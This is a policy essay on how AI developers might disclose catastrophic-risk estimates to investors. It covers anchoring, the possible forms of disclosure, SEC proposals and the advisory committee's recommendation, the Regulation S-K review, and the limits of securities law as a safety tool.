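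Even a poor number can influence people who know it is poor. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale found that professionals make the same mistake. They gave estate agents different asking prices for the same house, and the agents who saw higher prices gave higher valuations.

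A developer's published estimate of 1% could have the same effect on analysts, insurers and the staff who prepare next year's estimate. Staff could reduce this effect by making each new estimate before looking at the old one. But if a company publishes nothing, readers will rely on other numbers. Many have already seen Amodei's 10% to 25%, which is a poor guide to the risk from one company's products.

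Critics also worry that the risk of being sued leads companies to disclose less. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014) studied risk factors before and after the SEC made them compulsory in annual reports. While disclosure was voluntary, companies more likely to be sued disclosed more risks and updated them more. So fear of lawsuits seems to encourage warnings, but it doesn't encourage companies to publish probabilities, because they can get most of the legal protection without them. The warnings still have to be specific to earn that protection. The Pomerantz Monitor's *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026), from a law firm that represents investors, cites an analysis in which 11 large companies named AI as a threat to their reputation without explaining the cause. It warns that courts may give such boilerplate no weight.

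The most serious objection is that companies might stop estimating the risk. A similar dispute arose in American accounting in 2008, when the Financial Accounting Standards Board proposed that companies disclose more about possible losses from lawsuits, including more figures. Companies and lawyers objected that opponents in court would use the information, and the board dropped the project in 2012.

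A rule that made AI developers publish any estimate they had would give managers a reason not to make one. The security team might stop writing numbers down, and the company would find it harder to decide how much to spend on safeguards. Having no estimate would be worse for everyone than having one that stayed private. A better rule would require every large developer to make an estimate, whether or not it had to publish the result. The EU Code of Practice has roughly this requirement for developers that sign it, although it accepts ratings in words instead of numbers.

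### The possible forms

A company that wants to convey the likelihood or seriousness of a disaster has several options besides a bare percentage.

| Form | What it tells a reader | How to check it | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single number: "1% a year" | The company's best guess | Compare it with internal records, near misses and other companies' results | Choose a narrow event or a short period |
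| Range: "0.1% to 10% a year" | How uncertain the company is | Ask who holds each end of the range, and why | Make it so wide that nothing could contradict it |
| Defined verbal band: "low, meaning 0.1% to 1% a year" | The rough size of the risk | As for a number, and check that the definition stays the same | Shade an estimate to fall just below a boundary |
| Conditional estimate: "0.1% a year if our safeguards work as tested" | What the risk depends on | Test whether the condition holds | Choose a reassuring condition that may not hold |
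| Spread of staff views: "half our safety staff say 1% or more" | Whether insiders disagree | Have an outsider repeat the survey anonymously | Choose who answers |
| Scenario with costs: "a three-month suspension would cost us $17 billion in sales" | How a disaster would hurt the business, but not how likely it is | Compare the costs with the accounts | Choose a mild scenario |
| Third-party review | Whether an outsider who saw the evidence agrees | Examine the reviewer's access, independence and redactions | Limit the access, or quote only the conclusion |

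The size of a published probability depends on the event and period it covers. The developer could truthfully report its 1% annual risk as 0.25% by giving the chance per quarter. It could report an even lower figure by counting only attacks that disable at least ten hospitals. A regulator that required numbers would first have to define the event and the period.

Conditional estimates are informative because they show which assumption matters most. Suppose the annual chance of an attack is 0.1% if the safeguards work as tested and 9% if they don't, and the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that they don't. The overall chance is then about 1%. If the developer published only the 0.1%, its statement would be true but would leave out nine-tenths of the risk. It should therefore also publish its estimate for when the condition fails, and how likely that is.

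Verbal ratings with defined numerical ranges are a reasonable compromise for readers who want a quick answer. When Anthropic changed its rating from "very low" to "low", such ranges could have shown readers whether the risk had doubled or grown tenfold. The disadvantage is that a small difference near a boundary becomes important. If "low" ends at 1%, managers will much prefer an estimate of 0.9% to one of 1.1%, although nobody can tell the two risks apart.

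A staff survey can reveal disagreement that a company-wide figure hides. But many employees own shares, so even anonymous answers may be too optimistic. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's staff survey apply here too.

Bank stress tests are a precedent for publishing scenarios without probabilities. Since 2009, the US Federal Reserve has estimated how much large banks would lose in a severe recession, without predicting that the recession will happen. The Fed sets the scenario itself, so investors can compare the banks. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied the first test and found that investors had largely worked out which banks would need more capital, but not how much, and that share prices reacted to the size of the shortfalls.

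A regulator could similarly ask every AI developer what it would lose if governments suspended all advanced models for three months. The answers would help investors compare the companies even if nobody could agree on how likely a suspension was. But regulators have seen many recessions and no AI catastrophes, so their AI scenarios could easily omit the most important one.

For a risk from its own models, a developer would probably serve readers best by publishing a range, its best guess within that range, the main reason for the disagreement, and a scenario with estimated costs. An outside review would make these disclosures more credible. The case for an official company probability of human extinction is much weaker. The estimate would cover every developer's AI, the company would have no reliable method for producing it, and managers would be averaging their colleagues' opinions. Attributing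 the estimates to the senior people who hold them would be more informative and make clear that these are personal judgements.

### Proposals for new rules

The main proposals for AI disclosure would give investors more facts but wouldn't require a probability of catastrophe. For *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, a 2025 policy brief from the Social Science Research Council, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related current reports on Form 8-K, which 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. They used a small AI model to classify the 7,440 reports with enough extractable text, and it labelled two-thirds of these positive and 18% negative. Most reports concerned commercial matters such as licensing deals, and few discussed safety.

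This shows that investors rarely learn about AI dangers from current reports, but it doesn't show that companies are hiding incidents. Companies routinely use Form 8-K to announce deals, and the brief doesn't compare its results with reports on other subjects. Strauss and colleagues also found that many companies used the form's voluntary catch-all item, and they interpret this as a sign that companies are confused about where AI events belong.

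They make several proposals:

- The SEC should publish guidance on which AI risks and incidents are material, with examples such as systemic model failures and major outages.
- Form 8-K should have an item for material AI incidents, modelled on the one for cybersecurity.
- Annual reports should have a standing section on how the company uses and tests AI, who oversees it, and which outside suppliers it depends on.
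- Large private companies should find it harder to avoid public reporting.

Their definition of an AI incident requires a meaningful effect on the business, so a company might not have to file anything if its model broke into another organisation's system during a test but did no damage. The proposed guidance could partly fill that gap by having companies watch for unusual changes in measures such as how often users get past a model's safeguards, and then consider whether they need to report them. Those rates are much easier to verify than the probability of a catastrophe.

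The proposal on private companies responds to a 2012 law that raised the threshold for compulsory registration from 500 shareholders of record to 2,000, or 500 who are not accredited (wealthy or high-income) investors. An investment vehicle with many backers counts as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would count each backer instead, and they suggest capping private fundraising, for example at $1 billion over a company's lifetime. When they wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were all private. Anthropic has since listed and xAI now belongs to a listed company, so the proposal matters most for OpenAI.

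The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee advises the agency but can't make rules. According to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025), the committee adopted a recommendation on AI disclosure by 14 votes to 2, with two abstentions. Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the committee was concerned about a "lack of consistency" between companies. Under the recommendation, as freewritings.law summarises it, companies would define what they mean by AI and disclose how their boards oversee it, if they do. They would also report separately on AI's effects on internal operations and on consumers, where those effects are material.

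The guidance would help investors compare how companies use AI, but it would reveal little about catastrophic risk. A draft excerpted in *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025), a post on a securities-law site, would put the guidance under the existing items on business, legal proceedings, cybersecurity and MD&A. It leaves out risk factors, where the risk of a rare AI disaster would most naturally belong.

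Indemnify AI (2026), a private company, asked the SEC to go further and have companies disclose management's best dollar estimate. A dollar figure would be easy to compare, but it could hide the probability.

The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, was not persuaded that new AI rules were necessary. He told the committee that investors could rely on "our current principles-based rules", according to Nelson Mullins' *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI Related Disclosure Guidance*. Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw called the recommendation "very helpful" in her *Remarks at the Meeting of the Investor Advisory Committee* (2025). Atkins's approach avoids locking in definitions while the field is changing quickly, but companies can follow the current rules and still publish warnings as vague as Anthropic's.

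### The review of risk factors

In January 2026 Atkins invited comments on all of Regulation S-K. In a speech the next month, published as *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, he recalled supporting the 2005 rule that extended risk factors to annual reports. He and his colleagues had expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night", but he now described risk factors as disclosure "written by lawyers for lawyers".

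Atkins proposed shortening them through the safe harbour for widely publicised events that affect most companies, and through a shared list of general risks, such as natural disasters and new laws, which companies could refer to instead of writing their own. A supermarket could reasonably refer to an entry on AI catastrophe in that list, but an AI developer would need its own warning, because its models could cause the catastrophe and its safeguards could prevent it.

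The U.S. Impact Investing Alliance raised the same problem using the example of a factory on a flood plain, which faces a very different danger from a software company. A general entry about natural disasters would give the factory's investors too little information. The Alliance wants the SEC to make companies explain how each risk would affect them. This would improve many AI warnings without requiring a probability.

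Large companies and investors disagreed about the safe harbour too. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* reports that the US Chamber of Commerce supported it, while Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, argued that investors most need to know how a common danger affects each company and what its contingency plans are. Nasdaq asked the SEC to state that risk factors are only about the future. Depending on the wording, such a statement could weaken the argument that a company misleads investors by writing that something "could" happen after it already has, which worked against Alphabet and Facebook.

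The SEC has moved faster on other subjects. In late November, A&O Shearman described the agency's continuing line-by-line review of Regulation S-K and its formal proposals on executive pay, less frequent reporting and company size categories. The firm's account of disclosure reform included no proposal on risk factors.

A compromise rule might let a developer either publish a probability or explain why it hasn't. Atkins would probably oppose it, since he criticised similar "comply or explain" rules on corporate governance as “regulation by shaming”. Shareholders may also lose one way to ask for a probability. In September 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal the rule that entitles them to put proposals in a company's voting materials. After a repeal, state law and each company's own rules would determine whether they could still do so.

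### Is investor disclosure the wrong tool?

Some critics think securities law shouldn't be used to protect the public. In a December 2025 speech quoted in PLI's *Chairman Atkins' Speech*, SEC Chairman Atkins complained that interest groups, politicians and sometimes the SEC itself had "weaponized" disclosure to advance social and political agendas. His objection has little force against telling investors about a danger that could bankrupt a company, because they have a financial reason to want to know. It is stronger against requiring a developer to estimate deaths that wouldn't affect its shareholders financially.

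Congress used investor reports for a social purpose in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, with mixed results. The Act required companies to report whether certain minerals in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups profited from mining. Government auditors estimated that about two-thirds of the companies that filed the first reports couldn't determine where their minerals came from. Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim later linked the policy to more looting and violence against civilians.

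Another provision worked better. It required mining companies to include their safety records, which were already public, in their financial reports. Hans Christensen and colleagues found that injuries and safety citations fell at mines whose owners had to do this, compared with mines whose owners didn't, but productivity fell too. Safety information can evidently change a company's behaviour when investors see it. But those reports contained counts of real violations, so they are better evidence for disclosing AI incidents and failed tests than for disclosing estimated probabilities.

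Even accurate estimates wouldn't make investors want enough safety. Suppose the AI developer could spend $5 billion a year on safeguards that would halve the annual chance of an attack, from 1% to 0.5%. If the attack would cost investors $300 billion, the safeguards would save them an expected $1.5 billion a year, so investors would vote against the spending. If the attack also did $5 trillion of damage to everyone else, the same safeguards would save the public an expected $25 billion a year. Publishing the probability would let voters and officials see that difference, but a government would still have to require the safeguards, or make the company pay for much more of the damage, to get the developer to spend the money.
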